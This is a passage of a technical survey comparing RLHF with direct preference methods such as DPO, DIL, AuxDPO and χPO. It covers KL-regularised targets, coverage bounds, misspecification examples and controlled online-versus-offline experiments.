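The left side is the logarithm of the share of the reference model's responses that would pass the test. The right side is the RLHF objective at β = 1, and it falls short of the left side by exactly KL(π ‖ π*). Statisticians call the right side an evidence lower bound, and variational inference fits a distribution by maximising it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states, and describes it as a known result in research that treats control as inference.

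Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the main advantage of this reading is that it separates two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong, for example because the reward model favours long answers, or the policy may approximate the right target badly. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Reward maximisation without a KL term collapses, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL to an explicit target and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RLHF's. This is good evidence that the KL term is what preserves variety, but it doesn't remove the need for reinforcement-learning algorithms, since minimising the reverse KL to π* is the same optimisation problem as maximising reward with a KL penalty.

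They concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain Bai and colleagues' finding that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. Part of this pattern follows from the formula for π*. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy for any β increases expected reward by exactly s√(2 KL). But a policy partway through training need not be optimal for any β.

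The Bayesian reading applies only to the end of training, and developers often stop before then. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. It also cites a finding that, at the same KL distance, the penalty yields more reward according to the reward model but no more true reward. The higher reward-model score fits the theory, because π* has the highest expected reward of any policy at the same KL distance from the reference model. But the reward model defines the posterior, so the posterior includes the reward model's errors, and a higher score need not mean more true reward.

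### Two projections

Swamy and colleagues use the reverse KL identity to compare RLHF with direct methods. They treat each training stage as a projection, choosing the member of a set that is closest to a given distribution. A direct method projects the preference data onto the set of policies by forward KL. RLHF first projects the data onto the set of reward models by forward KL, then projects the chosen reward model's distribution onto the set of policies by reverse KL.

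Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference model. The second stage of RLHF then maximises E_π[r(y)] + H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y). The direct method is preference MLE with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. By the theorem, RLHF and the direct method return the same policy if the available reward models are exactly the functions log π(y | x) for the available policies π.

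Both routes begin by minimising the same logistic loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is r̂ = log π̂, where π̂ is the best-fitting policy. The target of the second stage is exp r̂, normalised, which is π̂. Since π̂ is an available policy, the second projection returns it unchanged. The proof does not depend on how many labels there are or which responses they cover, so both routes lead to the same policy even when poor data make it a poor one.

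Theorem 2.3 adds the reference model and compares RLHF with DPO, both at β = 1. The best reward model is still log π̂, but the target is now proportional to π_ref(y) · π̂(y). DPO matches the same scores with log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)], so its best policy is also proportional to this product. A network that can represent two distributions may not be able to represent their product, so the theorem also assumes realizability. Here, this means that the network can represent the policies that are best for DPO and for preference MLE out of all possible policies.

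Both theorems assume exact optimisation. For simplicity, the proofs also assume a single optimum, but Swamy and colleagues note that the argument extends to sets of optima. This extension matters for real data because a single preference pair for a prompt doesn't constrain the probabilities of the other responses, so many policies fit equally well. The two routes have the same set of best policies, but two training runs may reach different ones. When each pair has only one label, a best policy may not exist.

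The sets may also fail to match. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, DPO lowered the probability of the best response from 0.33 to 0.30. If the reward model instead has a free score for each response, it learns all three rewards with unlimited labels, and RLHF at the same β of 10 raises that probability to 0.35. To explain why RLHF does better in their experiments, Swamy and colleagues stress a different mismatch, in which good reward models are simpler than good policies.

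Theorem 2.4 concerns self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that trains on example answers alone. SPIN treats each example as the preferred response and a sample from the current policy as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues show that a version of SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected update as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The rejected samples contribute the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the policy's own output, which is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. Unlike the other two theorems, this one holds without any assumption about which policies or reward models are available.

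### Adding an entropy term

Theorem 2.2 uses an entropy bonus where RLHF has a KL penalty. *Beyond RLHF* proposes using both. It takes p*, the distribution assumed to lie behind the annotators' choices, as the target, and looks for the policy with the smallest reverse KL to it:

KL(π ‖ p*) = E_π[−log p*(y)] − H(π).

Nobody knows p*, but if annotators follow the paper's choice model with exponent γ, a reward model estimates γ log p*(y) plus a constant. Substituting this estimate, multiplying by γ and adding the usual penalty gives an objective to maximise:

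E_π[r(y)] + γ H(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Setting the weight of the entropy term to zero gives the RLHF objective. With an exact reward model, the two objectives have these optima:

- with the entropy term, π(y) ∝ p*(y)^(γ/(β+γ)) · π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ));
- without it, π(y) ∝ p*(y)^(γ/β) · π_ref(y).

The first is a weighted geometric mean, which moves towards p* as β falls. The second concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β falls. *Beyond RLHF* calls this the dilemma of RLHF, because with a fixed β the reference model keeps the policy away from p* however many labels there are, while shrinking β as labels accumulate makes the policy collapse onto one response.

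For the earlier three-response example, with p* = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), a reference model at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and γ = 1, the optima are:

| β | RLHF | With entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.26 |
| 1/3 | 0.19, 0.32, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.001, 0.018, 0.982 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.45 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |

At β = 1/3, before a smaller β makes it collapse, RLHF comes very close to p*, closer than the objective with the entropy term does at the same β. The dilemma concerns only the two extremes of β and doesn't settle how close a well-chosen value can come. *Beyond RLHF* tests this in a toy experiment with a vocabulary and a context size of 10, in which p* and the reference model are random distributions. For each number of labels, the researchers tried a wide range of β and kept the best result for each method. As the number of labels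 grew, the forward KL from p* to the policy fell towards zero with the entropy term but levelled off above zero for RLHF, because adjusting β alone cannot in general cancel the influence of an unrelated reference model.

The simulated data follow the paper's choice model, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how people choose. The random reference model is also unusually bad, since developers normally start from a model that already writes fluent and mostly sensible text.

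The entropy term can push the policy towards gibberish. Rewarding entropy is the same as penalising KL divergence from a uniform distribution, as Swamy and colleagues note, so the corrected objective at β = 0 is RLHF with a reference model that generates tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random 100-token responses have an entropy of about 1,080 nats, which adds 108 to the objective at γ = 0.1. A reward model trained only on fluent responses may not score gibberish far enough below good text to offset this bonus. The KL penalty protects against this, but any fixed β > 0 also keeps the policy away from p*.

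The correction made little difference to real models. *Beyond RLHF* compared the two objectives on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a human-written one. A 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate was 73.0% with the entropy term and 72.0% without it. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rates were 84.0% and 82.0%. Standard deviations across three runs were 0.7 to 1.0 points. The policies also ended at nearly the same KL distance from the reference model.

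### Imitation of the preferred responses

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, propose a third target, the distribution that the preferred responses come from, which they call π_chosen. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses fits the policy to π_chosen by forward KL. Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to the reference model reweighted by a trainable reward, π_ref(y) exp r_φ(y)/Z. Apart from a constant, the loss for one preferred response is

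−r_φ(y_w) + log Σ π_ref(y) exp r_φ(y).

This sum over all responses is intractable, so the paper replaces π_ref inside it with a distribution that gives probability one half to each of y_w and y_l. Up to a constant, the loss then becomes −log σ(r_φ(y_w) − r_φ(y_l)), the usual reward-model loss. The reinforcement-learning stage distils the reweighted model into the policy by minimizing reverse KL. The paper concludes that RLHF at β = 1 imitates the preferred responses and that its final policy is π_chosen.

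The replacement changes the answer, though. Suppose that the reference model writes a good and a bad response equally often, that both responses in each pair are its samples, and that annotators prefer the good one to the bad one three times out of four. A quarter of the pairs contain two good responses, a quarter contain two bad ones and half contain one of each, so 62.5% of preferred responses are good, and a policy that imitates them writes the good response 62.5% of the time. The reward gap is ln 3, so RLHF at β = 1 ends with a policy that writes the good response 75% of the time. A smaller β would raise that percentage.

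The conclusion does hold when the preferred responses come from π_chosen and the rejected ones are independent samples from the reference model, as when expert answers are paired with the reference model's samples. The reward model then learns log[π_chosen(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, and RLHF at β = 1 recovers π_chosen. Xiao and colleagues assume such data when they derive DPO as a special case of their framework.

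They also ask why supervised fine-tuning does worse than RLHF if both should end at π_chosen, and attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence when data are limited. For ordinary preference data, a simpler explanation may be that the two methods have different targets. In the example, the target for supervised fine-tuning has 62.5% good responses, and the target for RLHF has at least 75% whenever β is 1 or less.

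Xiao and colleagues' own method, direct imitation learning (DIL), needs no Bradley-Terry model. With ρ(y) = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), its default loss for a pair is ½ρ(y_l)² − ρ(y_w). If the rejected responses were samples from the reference model, minimizing this loss would give π_chosen. DIL uses the dataset's rejected responses instead, which in the example above moves the optimum from 62.5% to 75%, the same optimum as RLHF. On Reddit summaries, DIL's average win rate was 67.9%, against 64.4% for DPO. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 49.0% with DIL and 38.7% with DPO. Preferred responses also lost less probability under DIL, which may account for much of the improvement.

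### Which distribution to aim for

*Beyond RLHF* is right that RLHF does not generally converge to p*. Whether this is a fault depends on the target. If the target is the KL-regularised optimum, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), RLHF at a fixed β converges to it as labels accumulate, provided the reward model becomes exact and the policy can represent that optimum. Preference MLE does not converge to it, because its optimum without a penalty, proportional to exp(r(y)/γ), does not include π_ref.

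*Beyond RLHF* anticipates this reply and says that justifying a method by its convergence to the optimum of its own objective is a tautology. But the paper's guarantee has a similar weakness, because preference MLE converges to a p* that depends on γ, which the labels cannot determine.

*Beyond RLHF* also argues that a regulariser should fade as data accumulate. That is correct for a penalty that only makes up for a shortage of labels. In the Bayesian reading, however, the reference model is a prior over responses. More labels make the estimated reward more accurate without giving more weight to the evidence about any one response. Similarly, a doctor who learns a test's error rates more precisely must still consider how common the disease is.

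A commenter on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues that staying close to the reference model is principled if that model predicts the world well, because the feedback then selects a conditional distribution from a good predictor. The argument is weaker when the reference model has behaviors that developers want to remove. Bayes' rule does not set β, the weight on staying close to the reference model, and Korbak and colleagues describe β as a hyperparameter without a clear meaning.

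Treating p* as the target also implies that a model should produce responses in proportion to some power of how strongly people prefer them. For a factual question, this can put most of the probability on wrong answers. Suppose there are one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, and annotators prefer the correct answer to any given wrong one nine times out of ten. Under the plain Luce rule, p* gives the correct answer only 9/109, or 8%, of the probability. At γ = 0.1, the correct answer is about 3.5 billion times as probable as each wrong one, so the model almost always gives it. But the same γ would remove nearly all variety from responses to a request for story ideas, where preferences between ideas might be just as strong. RLHF can also use the reference model's probabilities for each prompt. If the reference model gives the correct answer half the time, RLHF at β = 1 raises this to 90%.

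Korbak, Perez and Buckley see reasons to keep a full distribution even when only the best answer matters. Developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty, and to improve on the single most likely answer by sampling several and combining them. Both uses work best when an answer's probability tracks its chance of being correct, which may differ from how strongly annotators prefer it.

Some goals concern the whole distribution. A developer might want half of a model's generated biographies to be about women, but no single biography is better or worse by that standard. A fixed reward for biographies of women achieves the balance only if the developer tunes it to the reference model. If the model starts at 20%, a reward of β ln 4 brings the share to 50%, but the same reward would bring a model that starts at 10% to only 31%. With Generative Distributional Control, the developer specifies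 the 50% share as part of the target and doesn't have to tune the reward by hand.

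## What each method needs from its data and model class

Even if a method has the right target distribution, training may not reach it, either because the preference pairs carry no information about some of the responses the trained policy writes or because the network cannot represent the target. RLHF and the direct methods handle each problem differently.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and that annotators have compared only the first two. Here are two policies that training might produce:

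| | First | Second | Third | KL to reference model | Largest ratio to reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy A | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 3.23 | 45 |

Both policies make the first response nine times as likely as the second, so they have the same DPO loss. But nine times out of ten, policy B writes the third response, which nobody has judged. A KL penalty estimated from each policy's own samples would distinguish them, because most of B's samples would be this third response, which has a log-ratio of ln 45, or about 3.8. At β = 1, the penalty is 2.9 points of reward higher for B than for A.

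RLHF includes this penalty, but its reward model's score for the third response is still a guess. The penalty gives less protection against a bad guess as β falls. At β = 1, RLHF would end at policy B only if the reward model scored the third response 5.5 points above the first, but at β = 0.1, a lead of 0.55 would be enough.

*Coverage* describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy would write. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it by the average ratio

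C^π = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

which is 1.6 for policy A and 40.5 for policy B. If a reward model has error e(y) on response y, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

E_π|e(y)| ≤ √(C^π · E_ref[e(y)²]),

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on those responses can therefore become an average error of at most 0.13 under policy A, but as much as 0.64 under policy B.

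### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that when the reference model supplies the pairs, DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. *Global coverage* means that, for some constant C, no policy is more than C times as likely as the reference model to produce any given response. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a given KL distance of the reference model.

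Their counterexample for DPO also has three responses, but the reference model gives the third zero probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the first two responses are both too low by 0.01. Each then loses about 9.5% of its probability to the third, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the RLHF objective minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be large. If the reference probability of the third response were e^(−200), the same small error would produce a divergence of about 19 nats.

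The proof shows that such a policy can have nearly correct implicit rewards on the data, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show DPO training would find that policy.

The positive result for RLHF holds because the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model is bounded. The policy must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −M and M, moving away from the reference model can gain at most 2M in reward, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2M/β. Local coverage then limits how far errors on the reference model's responses can grow under the new policy.

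Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also make RLHF fail if the reward model's scores were unbounded. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's log-ratios have no natural limit. The separation between RLHF and DPO thus depends on bounded rewards as well as on sampling from the policy. Even with bounded rewards, the KL limit can be very loose. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20 nats, and the formula for the optimal policy allows a response to become up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as before.

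Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO. It needs new samples from the policy but no labels for them. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. Like the penalty in preference MLE, this penalty doesn't indicate which unseen responses are good.

### Generalising to unseen responses

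Global coverage applies to each response separately, although responses share parameters in a neural network. Suppose three answers cite zero, one and two sources, and the reference model writes them equally often. The policy's only parameter is a factor that multiplies an answer's probability once for each source, before normalization. Annotators compare only the first two answers and prefer the one with a source three times out of four. DPO with β = 1 then sets the factor to 3 and gives the answers probabilities of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69, so the most likely answer is the one that annotators never compared.

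Both compared answers have become less likely, while the probability of the third has doubled. This is an improvement if annotators would like two sources best, but a mistake if they would find the second source unnecessary. Song and colleagues use a similar example to argue that it can be desirable for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses to both fall when the best response is missing from the data.

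*Beyond RLHF* uses a coverage coefficient that takes this kind of generalisation into account. Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses, and let p* be the target. For a policy π, let e_π(y) be the difference between γ log π(y) and γ log p*(y), after subtracting each term's average over μ. For a class of policies Π, the coefficient C_Π is the smallest number for which

E_{p*}[e_π(y)²] ≤ C_Π · E_μ[e_π(y)²]

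holds for every π in the class. It limits how much larger a policy's squared error can be on the target's responses than on those in the data.

In the example with sources, suppose the data contain the first two answers equally often. If the policy misjudges the effect of one source by d, the centred errors for the three answers are −d/2, d/2 and 3d/2. The average squared error is d²/4 on the data and 9d²/4 on the third answer, so the coefficient is at most 9, even though the third answer never appears in the data.

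If the model class contains only policies A and B from the first example and the data contain only the first two responses, the coefficient is infinite. If the reference model supplies the data instead, 2% of the responses are the third one. The coefficient is then 1 if A is the target and 44 if B is, since data that rarely contain a response are adequate for a target that rarely produces it.

### Three bounds on the distance to the target

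*Beyond RLHF* bounds the forward KL from p* to the trained policy for each of its methods. The reward model's class contains fewer functions than the policy class. Write N_Π and N_R for the number of policies and reward models, C_R for the coverage coefficient of the policies that the reward models define, and n for the number of preference pairs. Leaving out constants and a small term for the chance that a bound fails, Theorems 4, 6 and 7 give the first, second and fourth rows below:

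| Method | Bound on the forward KL | With invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Preference MLE | C_Π ln N_Π / (γ²n) | 50,000/n |
| Preference distillation on the same responses | C_Π ln N_Π / (γ²n) | 50,000/n |
| Preference distillation on responses from a better model | (C_0 ln N_Π + C_R ln N_R) / (γ²n) | 20,500/n |
| Reverse KL (RLHF with the entropy term) | ln N_Π / n + C_R ln N_R / (γ²n) | 1,500/n |

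The figures use γ = 1, ln N_Π = 1,000, ln N_R = 100, C_Π = 50, C_R = 5 and C_0 = 20, where C_0 is the coverage coefficient for responses from the better model.

All the bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halves them. The coverage coefficient comes partly from *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-Based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025). According to *Beyond RLHF*, directly following the proof in *Design Considerations* would give a rate of 1/√n, which requires four times the data to halve the error.

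The reverse KL method has the smallest bound because it uses the preference pairs only to train the reward model. The pairs have to cover only the possible errors of reward models in the smaller reward class. The policy then learns from its own samples, so the large policy class adds ln N_Π to the bound without a coverage coefficient.

Distillation instead trains the policy on pairs of responses from the data. Even if the reward model in the first example had learned the correct score for the third response, distillation on the pair of the first and second responses would not distinguish policy A from policy B. Under the reverse KL objective, most of B's samples would be the third response, so a low score for that response would penalize B.

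Distillation improves on preference MLE if the developer can train on responses that better represent the target, such as samples from a well-aligned starting model. The paper states the condition as C_0 < C_Π, but by its formula the resulting reduction must also exceed the term for learning the reward model, C_R ln N_R, which is small in the example.

#### How much the bounds settle

*Beyond RLHF* goes too far in presenting the comparison as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF tends to outperform DPO. The theorems cover preference MLE and a version of RLHF with an entropy term, not DPO and ordinary RLHF. They also give only upper bounds on error, and a method with a larger upper bound doesn't necessarily have a larger error. Showing that preference MLE is worse would require a lower bound on its error.

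The theorems also omit the KL penalty that preference MLE and preference distillation use in practice. This penalty would distinguish policy A from policy B, and including it in the analysis might narrow the gap between the methods.

The bounds are too loose to predict the error of a real model. They assume a finite policy class that contains the target. A network with seven billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(112 billion) settings, so ln N_Π can be as large as 78 billion. With 100,000 preference pairs, even the term without a coverage coefficient can then reach about 780,000 nats. The hidden constants can also grow exponentially with R, the maximum allowed distance between a response's log-probability and the average. Two responses with log-probabilities of −60 and −100 require R to be at least 20, and e^20 is 485 million.

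Training a policy on its own samples reduces how much the preference pairs have to cover, which the comparison identifies as a plausible source of benefit. Experiments are needed to measure how much a large model benefits.

### When no policy fits the rewards

All these bounds require a class that contains the target. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, and its answer depends on which pairs are most common, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example of a policy with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At β = 1, with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the results are:

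| Method and most common comparison | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, first with third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, first with second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, second with third | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, all equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
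| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

In the second row, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and does worse than no training. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the reversal begins when about 65% of the pairs compare the first and third responses. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end with a lower average reward than the reference model, because the policy class includes the reference model, whose penalty is zero.

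The reversal happens despite good coverage. The reference model gives every response a probability of one-third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which also assumes that DPO's implicit rewards are nearly correct on the data, because this policy class can't meet that assumption.

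Gopalan and colleagues assume in their general analysis that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, so the analysis may not apply to the small values developers often use.

To correct the error, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number δ to each response's implicit reward. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged, to a first approximation. In the example, δ must be equal for the first and second responses, so the implicit rewards must be −0.5, 0.5 and 0 to match rewards of 2, 3 and 1. This holds however often each pair appears, as long as the pairs connect all three responses. At β = 10 the resulting policy is almost identical to RLHF's. At β = 1 it gives the best response a probability of 0.51, compared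 with 0.66 under RLHF.

For a large network the restriction is harder to interpret. If there are more parameters than responses in the data, which is likely according to the paper, usually only zeros satisfy the restriction exactly, and the method reduces to DPO. AuxDPO then gets its extra freedom from enforcing the restriction only loosely. It still did well in the paper's tests. After training on general preference data with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO. The paper has no experiments comparing AuxDPO with RLHF.

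### When direct methods do better

RLHF's advantage in the last example depends on having the true rewards. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also consider reward models that are misspecified. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
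|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Two mirror-image examples show that the methods can really differ. Both have three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, a uniform reference model, and pairs that are all equally common. In one, the policy has the same form as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, so it can favor the first response over the third only by favoring the third over the second. The errors balance at θ = 0, so DPO stays at the reference model for any β. RLHF can instead sacrifice one of the good responses, and at β = 0.1 it puts nearly all its probability on the other and less than 0.01% on the bad one. Gopalan and colleagues object that the example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The gap also disappears when β is above about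 one-third.

In the other example, the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model must score the third response halfway between the first two. Its best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO recovers the best policy, which at β = 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

This second situation could arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. For example, Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a six-billion-parameter reward model. But a small reward model may still be adequate if the true reward is simple.

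When the reward and policy classes both fall short but contain the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO still perform equally well, in line with Swamy and colleagues' theorems. Online DPO can then beat both by collecting preferences on responses from the current policy, which changes the pairs it is fitted to. This comparison favours online DPO because it receives labels for new responses and RLHF does not. If the reward class is adequate and only the policy class falls short, online DPO can do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to follow the RLHF objective.

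Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in small experiments with GPT-2 Large. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Even when both classes are adequate, a policy may need more data than a reward model. A reward model scores complete responses, whereas a policy generates one token at a time, so its probability for the first token has to reflect the rewards of all the continuations that the reference model might generate. Shi and colleagues show that a reward that depends on only a few features can therefore require a policy that depends on many.

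The proof covers two-token responses in which each token has d features and only k of them affect the first token's reward. With n preference pairs, a reward model restricted to k features can reach a squared error of order k log d / n, while no method of fitting the DPO policy can do better than order d/n. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the DPO bound is about 100 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

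The theorem matters less in practice than this suggests. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², or 100 million pairs in this example, and finding the best k features is computationally hard. A more practical estimator has a guarantee of order √(k log d / n), which is about 0.001 at 100 million pairs, whereas d/n is 0.0001. The advantage is therefore proven only for the estimator that is hard to compute. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, however, ordinary reward models did learn better than DPO, and their lead was larger when there was less data.

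### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang and colleagues respond to poor coverage by changing the penalty. They argue that the KL divergence rises too slowly as a policy moves onto responses that the data barely cover. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 10%, this adds about 1.2 nats to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the χ² divergence, which equals C^π − 1. Since C^π controls how far reward errors can grow, a χ² penalty directly discourages the policy from relying on uncertain rewards.

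Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), combines the two penalties and changes one line of DPO. Write ρ(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y). With a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus half the χ² divergence, the reward that corresponds to the optimal policy is

r(y) = β[ρ(y) + log ρ(y)] + a constant,

and this expression replaces β log ρ(y) in the DPO loss. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that one response has a reward 1 point higher than another whose probability has not changed. Under DPO's formula the better response becomes 22,026 times as likely as under the reference model. Under the new one it becomes only about 8.8 times as likely.

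Huang and colleagues prove that how much data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than every policy in the class. The trained policy performs nearly as well as any well-covered policy and is never much worse than the reference model. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already given an algorithm with a similar guarantee, but Song and colleagues describe that algorithm as computationally intractable. They also conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't match the guarantee, because limiting the KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios.

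Huang and colleagues show that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not generally provide the same guarantee. The existing proofs require a convex policy class, which roughly means that any blend of policies in the class is also in the class. Language models do not meet this condition.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, where the goal is a Nash equilibrium, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if the data covers only a single policy. Their iterative version of χPO for this case needs broader coverage than that, but much less than global coverage.

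## Experiments comparing direct methods with reinforcement learning

In theory, either direct methods or reinforcement learning can perform better, depending on what the data cover and what the networks can represent. Reinforcement learning has done better in most experiments. But comparing DPO with PPO can't isolate the reason, because the two differ in the loss, the source of the responses and usually the amount of training. The most informative experiments change one of these at a time.

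### Comparisons from 2024

Xu and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and found that PPO did better. They argued that offline training is a harder optimisation problem, with extra local minima where a policy can get stuck. But the two methods also used different optimisers and different responses, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the harder optimisation problem caused the gap.

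Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss, IPO, for offline and online training. The offline runs used a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online runs, the current policy generated both responses, and a preference model trained on the same fixed pairs selected the winner. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

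On all four datasets, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were also higher. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. The offline results came from a sweep over settings and the online results from a single setting, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. Both online and offline win rates eventually fell as training continued.

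Tang and colleagues then tested several possible causes of the gap, but data diversity, response quality, the type of loss and network size did not convincingly explain it. Offline training did improve when the data contained responses close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of an online run. Offline policies were better than online ones at predicting which of two responses would be preferred, but worse at writing responses. The experiments were controlled, but they used models that were not state of the art even in 2024.

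### One optimiser and one set of labels

Swamy and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They used the Reddit summarisation data and models from Pythia, an open series of language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries. From that checkpoint, they trained both an offline DPO policy and a reward model on the same 92,900 preference pairs. The reward model was the same network with a single linear layer in place of its token outputs.

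For the online run, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. The loss, learning rate, β (0.05) and number of training steps matched those of the offline run, so only the pairs differed. The run was online in a weak sense, because the policy generated all its summaries before training began and none during the roughly 700 training steps of 128 pairs each.

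GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. Online DPO did clearly better, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they cut the preference data to smaller and smaller fractions. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a sampling error of about two points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also ran a round of online training starting from the finished DPO policy. The resulting policy beat one trained for the same number of steps on a second pass through the original pairs, even though the reward model was trained on the same labels as the DPO policy. The online policies also scored better on a measure that combines fit to the preference data with a KL penalty and does not involve the judge, GPT-4o, so they had not merely learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o rates highly.

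### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues' theorems imply that there should be no gap between direct methods and reinforcement learning, because the policy and the reward model had the same architecture, starting point and labels. They considered five explanations for the gap before proposing a sixth.

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues reply that these samples add no information about the annotators, and that in principle one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But in practice a network trains for a limited number of steps, and the responses it trains on can still affect the policy it learns.

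A second explanation, that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference model, probably accounts for only part of the gap. Adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well with no reference model. In the controlled runs, the gap remained even though both sides used the same regulariser.

Online training might instead make the optimisation easier. The two runs used the same optimiser, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. In a subtler version, fresh samples are like extra digits in a Sudoku that already has a unique solution. They add no information but make the solution quicker to find. To test this, the researchers had the policy write summaries for a further set of posts, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against a general benefit from redundant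 data, though the experiment added more prompts rather than sampling more frequently.

The fourth explanation is that reward models can learn from a wider range of responses than policies can. The original pairs came from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy when it started from that policy, but it only matched offline DPO when it started from the original policy. They expected the match because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of sample. Still, a single online round lost its lead once the offline pairs came from the policy's own distribution, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' result and suggests that the source of the responses matters.

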